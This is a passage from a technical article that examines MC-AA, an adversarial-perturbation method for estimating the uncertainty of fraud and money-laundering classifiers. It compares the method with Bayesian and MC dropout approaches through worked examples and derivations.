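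Wang and colleagues describe a later active learning method, introduced by Rangwani and colleagues in 2021, that limits the size of the perturbation and looks for the change that shifts the predicted probabilities the most. Like MC-AA, it measures how far the prediction moves within a fixed distance, whereas DeepFool looks for the distance at which the label flips.

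## Moving an input back and forth across the boundary

Alarab and Prakoonwit designed MC-AA for two-class problems, such as telling licit Bitcoin transactions from illicit ones. It tests for changes in the prediction within a fixed distance of the input. It needs no special training, so a bank could apply it to the fraud-detection network it already has.

### The algorithm

MC-AA supplies the label that FGSM needs by giving every test input the same arbitrary one, $\tilde{y}$, for example "legitimate". The procedure for one payment $x$ is then:

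1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label $\tilde{y}$ with respect to the payment's features, and keep only the sign of each entry.
2. Choose a maximum step $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and lay out evenly spaced step sizes from $-\varepsilon_{\max}$ to $\varepsilon_{\max}$, with 0 in the middle.
3. For each step size $\varepsilon_i$, make a copy $x_i = x + \varepsilon_i \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, \tilde{y})\big)$.
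4. Run every copy through the network and keep its softmax probabilities.
5. Compute the mutual information score of these predictions.

Because one step size applies to all the features, the user must first standardise each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method computes the gradient only once, at the original payment, so all the copies lie on one straight line.

Alarab and Prakoonwit spaced the steps $\varepsilon_{\max}/10$ apart. With both ends included, that spacing gives 21 values, although they report 20 copies when describing the experiments and 10 in the discussion. All three counts are lower than the 50 forward passes they used for MC dropout.

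Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022) did not see this saving in *Graph-Based LSTM for Anti-money Laundering*, where they used both methods to choose Bitcoin transactions for labelling. They used 10 copies per transaction for MC-AA and 50 passes for MC dropout, but a full run took 28.1 to 28.9 minutes with MC-AA and 27.1 to 28.3 minutes with MC dropout. They attribute the lack of a saving to the time needed to compute the perturbations. The totals also include repeated training of the network, which probably accounts for most of the time with either method.

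### A worked example

In the linear fraud classifier from earlier, a step of size $\varepsilon$ moves the margin by $5\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.4$ and only five copies, the steps are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They shift the margin by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, or by the same amounts in reverse order. The table gives the probability of "legitimate" for each copy of three payments. The scores use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum for two classes is 0.69 nats.

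| Margin of the payment | Shift −2 | Shift −1 | No shift | Shift +1 | Shift +2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.971 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

For the payment with a margin of 1.5, the five probabilities average 0.742. A prediction of 0.742 has an entropy of 0.570 nats, while the five predictions have an average entropy of 0.440 nats, so the score is the difference, 0.13. One of the five copies crosses the boundary. None of the copies of the payment with a margin of 4 cross it, but that payment's score is still above zero because their probabilities range from 0.881 to 0.998.

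The average of 0.742 is lower than the network's ordinary prediction of 0.818. In their money-laundering paper, Alarab and Prakoonwit argue that averaging leaves the prediction unchanged, because to first order a step forwards raises the output by as much as a step backwards lowers it. This holds only for small steps. Here, raising the margin by 2 adds 0.15 to the probability and lowering it by 2 subtracts 0.44, because the softmax curve flattens as it approaches 1.

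In a linear model, the averaged prediction is always on the same side of 0.5 as the ordinary prediction, so the label doesn't change, but in a deep network it can end up on the other side. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification*, use the averaged prediction to decide whether the classifier was right, so they might count a few mistakes that the original network didn't make and miss a few that it did.

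### Why the arbitrary label is harmless with two classes

It seems odd to compute a gradient for a label that is wrong for many of the inputs. With two classes it makes no difference. The softmax probabilities depend only on the margin $m$, here the logit for "legitimate" minus the logit for "fraudulent". If $p$ is the probability of "legitimate", the gradients of the loss for the two possible labels are

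$$\nabla J_{\text{legitimate}} = -(1-p)\,\nabla m \qquad\qquad \nabla J_{\text{fraudulent}} = p\,\nabla m$$

Both gradients lie along $\nabla m$, in opposite directions. Taking the sign removes the factors $1-p$ and $p$, so changing the assumed label only reverses the direction of every step. The grid contains $-\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$, so the same copies appear in reverse order, which does not change the score. The argument applies to any two-class softmax network, linear or deep.

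It does require an exactly symmetric grid. Programmers often write loops that leave out the last step, here $+\varepsilon_{\max}$. In the five-step example, the payment with a margin of 1.5 would then score 0.07 if the assumed label is "legitimate" and 0.11 if it is "fraudulent". The gap would be much smaller with 20 steps, but anyone who reproduces the method should include both ends.

### In a linear model, the score ranks inputs as softmax confidence does

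A linear model has the same weights $w$ everywhere, so the sign of the gradient is the same for every payment, apart from a possible reversal. The copies of a payment with margin $m$ therefore have margins

$$m + \varepsilon_i \|w\|_1$$

and the shifts $\varepsilon_i\|w\|_1$ are identical for all payments. Nothing else about the payment enters the score. Because the grid is symmetric, payments with margins of 1.5 and −1.5 get the same score, so the score depends only on the absolute margin $|m|$, as two-class softmax confidence does. If the MC-AA score falls steadily as $|m|$ grows, the two measures rank all payments identically and must have the same AUROC and AURC.

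When the steps are small, the score does fall in this way. Smith and Gal related the mutual information score to the variance of the softmax probabilities by expanding the logarithm around a probability of 1. Expanding around the average prediction instead gives a more accurate result for small changes:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{p_c}$$

where the variance of each class's probability is taken over the copies. A small shift $s$ in the margin changes the probability by $p(1-p)s$. Substituting this for both classes gives

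$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_1^2\;\overline{\varepsilon^2}$$

with $\overline{\varepsilon^2}$ standing for the mean of the squared step sizes. Only $p(1-p)$ differs between payments. It is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.149 at a margin of 1.5 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it keeps falling from there.

For very large steps, nearly every copy has a probability close to 0 or 1. The average entropy of the separate predictions is then close to zero, and the score depends on the share of copies that land on the other side of the boundary. For a payment with L-infinity radius $r$ below $\varepsilon_{\max}$, a fine grid puts a share of about $\frac{1}{2}(1 - r/\varepsilon_{\max})$ there, so

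$$I \approx H\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with that probability. The score falls from 0.69 nats on the boundary to about zero at $r = \varepsilon_{\max}$. In a linear model the radius is the margin divided by a constant, so the ranking again matches softmax confidence.

The pseudocode in the original paper describes a network that returns 0 or 1 for each copy. Implementing this literally, without the probabilities, gives the large-step formula at every step size. Every payment whose label never flips would then score zero, so the method could not rank those payments against each other.

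A grid with large steps can break the pattern. If five copies shift the margin by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, a payment on the boundary scores 0.55 nats, but one with a margin of 5 scores 0.66. For the payment on the boundary, the unshifted copy has a probability of 0.5, and its high entropy lowers the score. At a margin of 5, the classifier is confident about all five copies, predicting fraud for two and no fraud for three. With 21 copies, the shifts would have to reach 100 in each direction for the steps to be this large.

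With a linear fraud classifier and a fine enough grid, the bank would run one backward and 21 forward passes per payment but learn no more about the order of its payments than it would from a single forward pass.

### Where the slope varies

In a deep network the gradient differs between inputs, and MC-AA can depart from softmax confidence. If the network is close to linear over the range of the steps, the small-step formula still applies with the local gradient in place of the weights:

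$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1^2\;\overline{\varepsilon^2}$$

The score is now the product of two factors, one from softmax confidence and the other from the square of the slope. The next table shows the score for the three payments that illustrated the radius in a deep network, plus a fourth that lies exactly on the boundary.

| Margin | L1 norm of the gradient | Softmax confidence | L-infinity radius | Small-step score, relative to the first payment |
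|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 4.6 | 92 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.7 |

The payment with a confidence of 0.99 has an MC-AA uncertainty score 22 times higher than the one with a confidence of 0.82 in the first row. It also has a smaller radius, so it is the more doubtful of the two by both measures. But the payment on the boundary, which has the smallest possible radius, has an MC-AA score of only 1.7, because the slope there is shallow and small steps barely change the payment's probability.

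This conflicts with the usual description of MC-AA as a way to find inputs near the boundary. With small steps, the score measures how much the probability moves, and a steep slope can matter more than a short distance to the boundary. With large steps, the score depends mainly on the share of copies that land across the boundary, and the payments are ranked by their radii along the FGSM line. The choice of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ therefore partly determines what the score measures.

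### Choosing the maximum step

In the linear example, a larger $\varepsilon_{\max}$ raises every score. The table uses five evenly spaced copies each time.

| Margin of the payment | $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.4$ | $\varepsilon_{\max} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Suppose the bank sends every payment with a score above 0.1 to its analyst. The analyst sees none of the three payments at the smallest setting, two at the middle setting and all three at the largest. Some of the extra payments will be ones the classifier got wrong, so the bank misses fewer errors, and others will be false alarms, which the classifier got right. Alarab and Prakoonwit describe this trade-off and prefer to risk more false alarms, because someone can check a correct prediction but nobody will check a wrong one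 that looks certain. That is reasonable up to a point, because the bank could also avoid missing any errors by flagging every payment.

Their thresholds lie on a scale from the lowest score in the test set to the highest, which reduces but does not remove the effect of $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The payment with a margin of 4 has 7% of the boundary payment's score at the smallest $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and 58% at the largest, so a threshold halfway up the scale would flag it only at the largest.

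In this linear model, the bank could get the same result by keeping $\varepsilon_{\max}$ fixed and lowering its threshold, because the order of the payments is the same in every column. In a deep network, changing $\varepsilon_{\max}$ can also change the order. Finding the value that gives the best order requires labelled examples, because the labels show which predictions are mistakes. Alarab and Prakoonwit chose the value with the highest AUROC for detecting mistakes on a validation set separate from the test data.

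This gave 0.1 for Bitcoin transactions and 0.00081 for accounts on Ethereum, another blockchain. Both datasets had standardised features, so the units were the same, but the values differ by a factor of more than 120, so there is evidently no setting that a bank could simply copy. The Ethereum validation set had only about 980 accounts, a tenth of 9,841. Retraining can also change a network's slopes, and therefore how far a given step moves the margin, so the bank might have to tune $\varepsilon_{\max}$ again for each new version.

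The Ethereum value of $\varepsilon_{\max}$, 0.00081, is puzzlingly small. A step of that size can shift the margin by one logit only if the gradient has an L1 norm of over 1,200, an average of about 44 for each of the 28 features. Unless the network was that steep, the small-step formula applies, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ multiplies every score by the same constant. This does not change the ranking, so the exact value should hardly have affected the AUROC. The AUROC at different values of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

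A demonstration in the same paper raises a similar doubt. Alarab and Prakoonwit generated 12,000 points in two round clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. They trained a small network to separate the clusters and ran MC-AA with $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.005$. The points with high scores formed a band along the boundary. Alarab and Prakoonwit describe the method as forcing points where the classes overlap to move back and forth between them.

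Few of the misclassified points can have moved back across the boundary. If the clusters are equally large and the network found the best possible boundary, about 28 of the 12,000 points lie on the wrong side of it. A step of 0.005 in each feature would bring only two or three of them back across. The others can still get higher scores without changing label, because the softmax probability changes quickly near the boundary.

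Alarab and Prakoonwit make their strongest claim about mistakes in the overlap between classes. They argue that MC dropout gives many of these mistakes low uncertainty because it moves the boundary only slightly, while MC-AA catches them. But MC-AA's score depends only on the network and the input's features. If a thief's supermarket payment has exactly the same features as one of the owner's, both get the same score at every setting, and the bank cannot flag one payment without flagging the other.

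A larger $\varepsilon_{\max}$ widens the band of flagged payments around the boundary, but the method still misses confident mistakes far from the boundary. Smith and Gal point out that the mutual information score cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If every copy of a payment has a probability of at least 0.99 of being legitimate, its score is at most 0.056 nats, even if the payment is fraudulent.

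### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the arbitrary label starts to matter. Suppose a network sorts payments into legitimate, stolen card and account takeover (a criminal has logged in as the owner). If MC-AA assumes "account takeover" for every payment, the copies move mainly towards and away from that class. Even if the network can barely tell whether a payment is legitimate or made with a stolen card, it might then give nearly the same prediction for every copy.

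In their multi-class paper, Alarab and Prakoonwit replace the arbitrary label with the network's predicted class. Positive steps make the predicted class less likely, at least at first, and negative steps make it more likely. They tested this version on handwritten digits and on Cora, a set of 2,708 academic papers in seven subjects, linked by citations. They used a step of $\varepsilon_{\max}/5$, with $\varepsilon_{\max}$ set to 0.2 for the digits and 0.15 for Cora.

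Neither dataset suits straight-line steps perfectly. The digits have pixel values between −1 and 1, and the method clips any copy that leaves this range. A pixel already at one end can therefore move in only one direction, so the copies no longer lie on a straight line. Cora uses 1 or 0 to record whether each of 1,433 words appears in a paper, so a copy with a value of 0.15 for a word doesn't correspond to any real paper.

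The larger problem is that the steps may never take an input out of its predicted class. Alarab and Prakoonwit encountered this on Cora, where they tried six types of graph neural network. These networks classify each paper from its own words and those of the papers linked to it. MC-AA did poorly with one of them, LEConv. They attribute this to the sign function, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. They didn't test this explanation, and it is at best incomplete, because the sign function also discards those sizes in the two-class version.

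The loss itself provides another reason. With logits $z_c$ and predicted class $\hat{y}$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(x, \hat{y}) = \sum_{c \neq \hat{y}} p_c\,\nabla (z_c - z_{\hat{y}})$$

Each term points towards one rival class and is weighted by that class's probability. If two rivals lie in different directions, the sum may point towards neither.

Suppose the network labels a payment with two features legitimate, and the logit for that class is 0.9 above those for stolen card and account takeover. Raising the first feature by one unit narrows the gap to stolen card by 5 and widens the gap to account takeover by 4. Raising the second by one unit widens the gap to stolen card by 4 and narrows the gap to account takeover by 5. Since the other two classes have equal probabilities, the gradient has two equal positive entries, and a positive step raises both features.

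Raising both features by 0.2 reduces the lead of "legitimate" over each rival by only 0.2 logits, to 0.7. Raising the first feature and lowering the second, to target "stolen card" alone, would shrink the lead by 9 logits per unit and flip the label at a step of 0.1. With five copies and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.2$, the payment's score is about 0.0025 nats along the direction MC-AA uses and about 0.25 nats along the direction aimed at "stolen card". DeepFool avoids this problem by measuring the distance to each rival separately.

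The sign function makes no difference in that example, because the two entries are already equal, but it can make the problem worse in other cases. If the two rivals' effects on a feature almost cancel, the gradient's entry for that feature is small, but the sign function still turns it into a full step. That step may move the payment away from its nearest rival.

Alarab and Prakoonwit avoided this failure by reducing the problem to two classes. They took Cora's class 4, which had the most errors, merged the other six classes into one, and retrained LEConv. With only one other class, there are no competing directions to average, so the sign step is again the fastest way to reduce the margin if the network is close to linear. MC-AA did better on this task than the other methods they tried. Merging classes does not help when the boundary curves away from the line.

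The new network only predicts whether a paper belongs to class 4. It may assign a high probability that a paper does not, even when the original network assigns similar probabilities to two of the other six subjects. To cover every subject, a user would need to train seven networks, run MC-AA on each, and combine the seven scores into one. Alarab and Prakoonwit do not provide a rule for combining them. Picking the class with the most errors also requires labels.

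The conversion isn't always necessary, since MC-AA worked well on the digits without it. But Alarab and Prakoonwit acknowledge that they don't know in advance which multi-class problems suit the method. A year later, in *Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks* (2023), they tested it on more graph neural networks, but only on two-class tasks.

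## Whether changing inputs measures the same thing as changing weights

MC-AA uses a mutual information score taken from Bayesian methods. In their original paper, Alarab and Prakoonwit also present MC-AA as a special case of approximate Bayesian inference, valid when the steps are very small. If that were right, the bank could interpret a high MC-AA score like disagreement within a Bayesian neural network, as a sign that the training data did not determine the label.

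### The claimed equivalence

The argument concerns a network with a single layer, in which $w_{kj}$ is the weight from feature $k$ to output $j$. It has five steps:

1. A Bayesian network averages over many settings of the weights. Each setting equals the trained weights plus small changes, $w_{kj} + \delta w_{kj}$.
2. With those weights, output $j$ has the value $\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \sum_k x_k\,\delta w_{kj}$.
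3. If the input changes by $\delta x_k$ and the weights stay fixed, output $j$ has the value $\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \sum_k \delta x_k\, w_{kj}$.
4. The two values are equal if every feature changes by the same proportion as its weights:

$$\frac{\delta x_k}{x_k} = \frac{\delta w_{kj}}{w_{kj}}$$

5. This condition holds when the changes are very small, so MC-AA with a very small $\varepsilon$ is a form of Bayesian inference.

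Step 1 is fine as notation, but it leaves out the posterior, which makes a method Bayesian by favouring weights that explain the training data. Alarab and Prakoonwit treat a small change to the weights as equivalent to adding a prior, but a prior is a distribution over weights, so the two are not equivalent. The rest of the argument doesn't use the training data.

The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct, and it extends to deep networks because the later layers receive the input only through the first layer. If changing the first-layer weights has the same effect on that layer's outputs as changing the input, the final predictions will also match.

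Step 4 asks for more than it needs. Two sums can be equal although their terms differ. Take two features with values of 1 and weights of 1. Raising both features by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, and so does raising one weight by 0.2 and leaving the other alone. This helps the authors' case, because it makes matching outputs easy to find. For any input that isn't all zeros, the weight change

$$\delta w_{kj} = \frac{x_k}{\|x\|_2^2} \sum_l \delta x_l\, w_{lj}$$

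reproduces a given input change exactly, at every output and for steps of any size.

The matching weight change is different for each input. Suppose an FGSM step raises the standardised amount of a payment by 0.1. Under the condition in step 4, the matching weight increase is 20% for a payment with an amount of 0.5, but 5% for a payment with an amount of 2. A Bayesian network uses the same posterior for every payment. To turn MC-AA into a Bayesian method, we would need a separate distribution over the weights for each payment, chosen after seeing the payment.

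The condition also requires all the weights leaving a feature to change by the same percentage, because its left side does not depend on $j$. The first layer of the Bitcoin network had 100 units, so 100 weights per feature would have to change by the same percentage, whereas a posterior normally lets them vary separately.

Step 5 is wrong because two small changes need not be equal. If a feature changes by 0.2% and its weight by 0.1%, the first change is twice the second, and it remains so after both shrink by a factor of a thousand. The difference between the outputs vanishes as the changes approach zero, but so does the MC-AA score, because all the copies become identical. By this reasoning, any two ways of disturbing a network would be equivalent. The width of a real posterior depends on the data and the prior, and it doesn't shrink when someone chooses a smaller $\varepsilon$.

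At the settings Alarab and Prakoonwit used, the changes are often not small either. If a feature has a value of 0.01 and the step is 0.1, their maximum for Bitcoin, the relative change is 1,000%. A weight of 0.05 would have to become 0.55 to match it. If the feature is exactly zero, no weight change can match the step. MC-AA's standardised features are centred on zero, so values near zero are common. If the features were normally distributed, about 8% of values would lie within 0.1 of zero, or about 13 of the 165 features in a typical Bitcoin transaction.

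Alarab and Prakoonwit also suggest that MC dropout can approximate MC-AA for some combination of dropout rate and $\varepsilon_{\max}$, but they neither derive nor test this. In the toy experiment by Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, MC dropout barely responded to more noise on the inputs, which is a reason to doubt that changing inputs and changing weights are interchangeable.

### What the two scores have in common

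Both kinds of method do respond to inputs near the decision boundary, and a little algebra shows why. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, approximate a two-class network by a straight line in its weights. Let $d$ be the gradient of the logit margin with respect to the weights, and let $\Sigma$ be the posterior covariance, a matrix that records how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. The variance of the margin is then

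$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{weights}}(m) \approx d^\top \Sigma\, d$$

MC-AA has a counterpart. With $s$ for the vector of signs that FGSM uses, the variance of the margin over the copies is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{copies}}(m) \approx \nabla_x m^\top \big(\overline{\varepsilon^2}\, s s^\top\big) \nabla_x m = \overline{\varepsilon^2}\, \|\nabla_x m\|_1^2$$

In both cases a gradient stands on each side of a covariance. Either variance can go into the small-step formula for the mutual information score:

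$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

MC-AA and the weight-based methods share the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest on the decision boundary, so they flag many of the same inputs.

The two variances have little in common. In a linear classifier, a small change in a weight changes the margin in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so $d$ is the payment's feature vector $x$. The Bayesian variance is $x^\top \Sigma x$, which differs between payments and depends on the training data through $\Sigma$. The MC-AA variance is the same for every payment, and the user sets its covariance by choosing $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

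In practice, Kristiadi and colleagues obtain $\Sigma$ from a Laplace approximation. This places a bell-shaped distribution over the trained weights and sets its covariance to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log posterior. The negative log posterior includes one term for every training example. If moving the weights in some direction would make many examples fit worse, the curvature in that direction is high and the variance is low.

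In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) replaced the weight covariance $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally uncertain. On a small problem with a symmetrical pair of boundaries, the resulting uncertainty peaked along the boundaries and was the same on both halves of the input space. When they instead estimated the covariance from the data in only one half, uncertainty rose in the half without examples and fell in the other. The covariance therefore connects the score to where the data are, and MC-AA has no equivalent.

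Their other results suggest that this loss often matters less than one might expect. They compared the identity version with slow but accurate sampling from the posterior on three two-class problems, and found rank correlations of 0.99, 0.68 and 0.44. Using a Laplace covariance barely improved these, to 0.99, 0.70 and 0.46. Where the training data cover the inputs fairly evenly, closeness to the boundary seems to explain much of the ranking.

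This gives MC-AA only limited support, because Grünefeld and colleagues used weight gradients and MC-AA uses input gradients. Their test also compares inputs within one trained network, so it cannot show whether the network as a whole had enough data. On a nonlinear regression problem, which has no decision boundary, the Laplace covariance did help considerably, raising the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

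### The same boundary from 100 or 100,000 examples

Suppose two banks train the same kind of fraud classifier, one on 100 payments and the other on 100,000, and end up with identical weights. Both networks give one payment a margin of 1.5. They also make the same prediction for every FGSM copy of it, so with the five copies and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.4$ used earlier, both MC-AA scores are 0.13 nats.

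The Bayesian scores differ greatly. If the extra examples resemble the first 100 and the prior has little weight, the second bank's Hessian is a thousand times larger and its variance a thousand times smaller. Suppose the margin is estimated at 1.5 for both banks, with a variance of 0.09 at the first (a standard deviation of 0.3). The variance at the second is then 0.00009 (a standard deviation of about 0.01), and the mutual information score falls from about 0.007 nats to 0.000007.

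Some methods that vary the weights fail this test. MC dropout's predictions depend only on the trained weights and the dropout rate, so it too would give both banks the same score if they used the same rate. A deep ensemble would usually pass, even though it has no explicit covariance, because networks trained from different random starts would usually agree more after training on 100,000 payments than on 100.

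### A payment in a zone of overlap

The second bank has seen thousands of payments like the thief's supermarket purchase, half of them fraudulent, and its classifier correctly gives this one a fraud probability of 0.5. With a margin variance of 0.00009, the Bayesian mutual information is about 0.00001 nats, so nearly all of the 0.69 nats of entropy is aleatoric. MC-AA, however, gives this payment 0.18 nats, more than it gives any payment further from the boundary in the linear example.

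The Bayesian score and MC-AA's score use the same formula but measure different things. The Bayesian score is the mutual information between the label and the weights, so it measures how much seeing one label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. MC-AA's score is the mutual information between the label and the step size $\varepsilon$. The user chose the step size, so nobody is uncertain about it, and the usual reason for calling the score epistemic does not apply.

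Alarab and Prakoonwit are imprecise on this point. They define overlap between classes as aleatoric and claim that MC-AA is good at finding it, but they also describe mutual information as a measure that others sometimes call epistemic. The distinction hardly matters to a bank that wants to catch mistakes, because the classifier will misclassify half of the supermarket payments regardless, and a high score sends them to the analyst. But it matters if the bank uses the score to choose payments for labelling, as Alarab and Prakoonwit did in their money-laundering study, because labels for well-sampled supermarket payments would teach the classifier almost nothing.

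### A mistake deep inside the wrong class

Alarab and Prakoonwit claim that MC-AA catches errors that MC dropout misses. Their example is a point whose true class is 0 but which lies among examples of class 1. They argue that the surrounding examples stop dropout from moving the decision boundary past the point, whereas MC-AA moves the point itself.

The first half of the argument is broadly right. Many training examples near the point determine the weights that matter there, so a well-fitted posterior gives the point a low variance. But moving the point doesn't solve the problem, because MC-AA never uses the true label. A class 0 point surrounded by class 1 points therefore gets much the same score as its correctly classified neighbours. The only way to flag it is to raise $\varepsilon_{\max}$ until the method flags the whole neighbourhood.

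The paper's demonstration with two round clusters shows the drawback of this. The best possible boundary leaves about 28 of the 12,000 points on the wrong side. The table gives the expected numbers if we flag every point whose label changes at some step up to $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

| $\varepsilon_{\max}$ | Mistakes flagged, out of 28 | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 37 |
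| 0.1 | 24 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 510 |

The mistakes furthest from the boundary are the hardest to catch without raising false alarms. Doubling $\varepsilon_{\max}$ from 0.1 to 0.2 catches about four more of them and adds nearly 400 false alarms. Flagging the same number of points by lowest softmax confidence would select exactly the same points, because the ideal classifier here is linear.

MC dropout has a similar adjustment. A higher dropout rate moves the boundary further, and a lower threshold flags more points, including some that the boundary never reaches but whose probabilities vary a little. MC-AA may still rank mistakes better than dropout on real data, but only measurements can settle that. The argument about moving points across the boundary gives no reason to expect that, deep inside a class, MC-AA's score will be higher for mistakes than for correct predictions.

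### A payment far from all training data

Kristiadi and colleagues begin with a theorem that Hein and colleagues proved in 2019. Scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network without limit makes the softmax confidence approach 1, whatever the training data were. This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Far enough out, the input stays within one linear piece, and the margin grows in proportion to the distance.

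MC-AA inherits this overconfidence. Within one linear piece, the gradient is constant, so the FGSM steps shift the margin by the same amounts however far away the input is. Once the margin is much larger than those shifts, every copy gets nearly the same prediction and the score falls towards zero. The robust radius has the same problem because it grows with the margin.

In the Bayesian calculation, the variance grows too. Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the averaged prediction by dividing the margin by a term that contains its variance:

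$$z(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, d^\top \Sigma\, d}}$$

They then turn $z$ into a probability in the usual way. The decision boundary doesn't move, because $z$ is zero exactly where $m$ is. Far away, the margin $m$ and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a limit.

Suppose a linear model without a constant term gives a payment through the new wallet app a margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens when all the payment's features grow. The MC-AA column again uses five copies, which shift the margin by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

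| Features multiplied by | Margin | Softmax confidence | Bayesian confidence | MC-AA score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 50 | above 0.999 | 0.69 | about 0 |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a limit exists for two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. A distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough, so the remedy requires little computation. However, the limit can still be high. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the Bayesian confidence would level off at 0.9997. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) proposes a remedy for the remaining overconfidence.

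Bayesian uncertainty thus depends on how much the plausible networks disagree. Grünefeld and colleagues are right that it does not measure distance from the data, but their claim that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its boundary is too strong. At every distance in the table, 31% of the networks drawn from the posterior would label the payment fraudulent. The claim holds only if the data determine the weights well enough for nearly all plausible networks to agree.

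How these methods do on real unfamiliar inputs is a matter for experiment, but on this case the theory clearly favours weight-based uncertainty.

### The dispute over mutual information

The comparison so far assumes that the mutual information score of a Bayesian network isolates epistemic uncertainty. Many researchers treat this as settled. Gillis and Trappenberg describe splitting total entropy into average entropy and mutual information as standard in active learning, deciding which predictions to withhold, and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on image classifiers, calls the score "a clear indicator of epistemic uncertainty". *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) extends this split by dividing the epistemic part among the classes. For a fraud classifier with several classes, that would show which kind of fraud the networks' predictions differ on.

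Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict and not ignorance. If an analyst knows nothing about a payment and considers every fraud probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. A second analyst is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 and considers each equally likely. She knows more, because she has ruled out everything in between, but her mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum.

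Whether this is a fault depends on how the score is used. It was originally meant for choosing which payment to label next, and it ranks the two correctly for that purpose, because the second analyst would learn everything from one label while the first would still be unsure of the probability. But it ranks them the wrong way round if it is used to measure how little someone knows. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is sound and object to the interpretation.

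They also criticise the score for changing when a belief shifts without widening. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 is as wide as one spread from 0.45 to 0.85, but they report a score of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. The 0.08 seems to be an error, since the formula gives 0.043. Their objection still holds, but the effect is tiny in this example.

The score, mutual information, cannot fall when a belief spreads out around the same average, contrary to another of their objections. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading a belief in this way cannot raise the average entropy, and it doesn't change the entropy of the average. Their counterexample doesn't keep the average the same, because it compares beliefs with averages of 0.7 and 0.5.

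Grünefeld and colleagues repeat all three criticisms and use variance instead. They split the variance of a label into $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, which they treat as aleatoric, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, which they treat as epistemic. This fixes the problem with moving a belief but not the problem with the two analysts, because the better-informed analyst still has the higher epistemic variance, 0.25 compared with 0.083.

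The experiments of Wimmer and colleagues are more worrying than their axioms. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and Laplace approximations with ten draws, on handwritten digits and small photographs, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. More data should not change the aleatoric uncertainty, but the estimate of it fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, so those estimates evidently included some uncertainty that came from having too little data.

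Another of their tests resembles MC-AA in that it moves inputs towards the boundary between classes. They trained networks to tell upright rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. With the ensemble, the extra uncertainty was mostly classed as noise (aleatoric), roughly as Wimmer and colleagues expected. With the Laplace approximation, most of it was classed as ignorance, and the aleatoric estimate barely changed. So even two Bayesian-style methods can differ on whether uncertainty near the boundary comes from noise or ignorance.

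*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty exactly only if every network is perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration can shift some epistemic uncertainty into the average entropy, which makes the mutual information too low. *JUCAL* (2026) uses this split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but warns that a low aleatoric value should not usually be taken as certainty that noise is absent. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when the data contain substantial noise.

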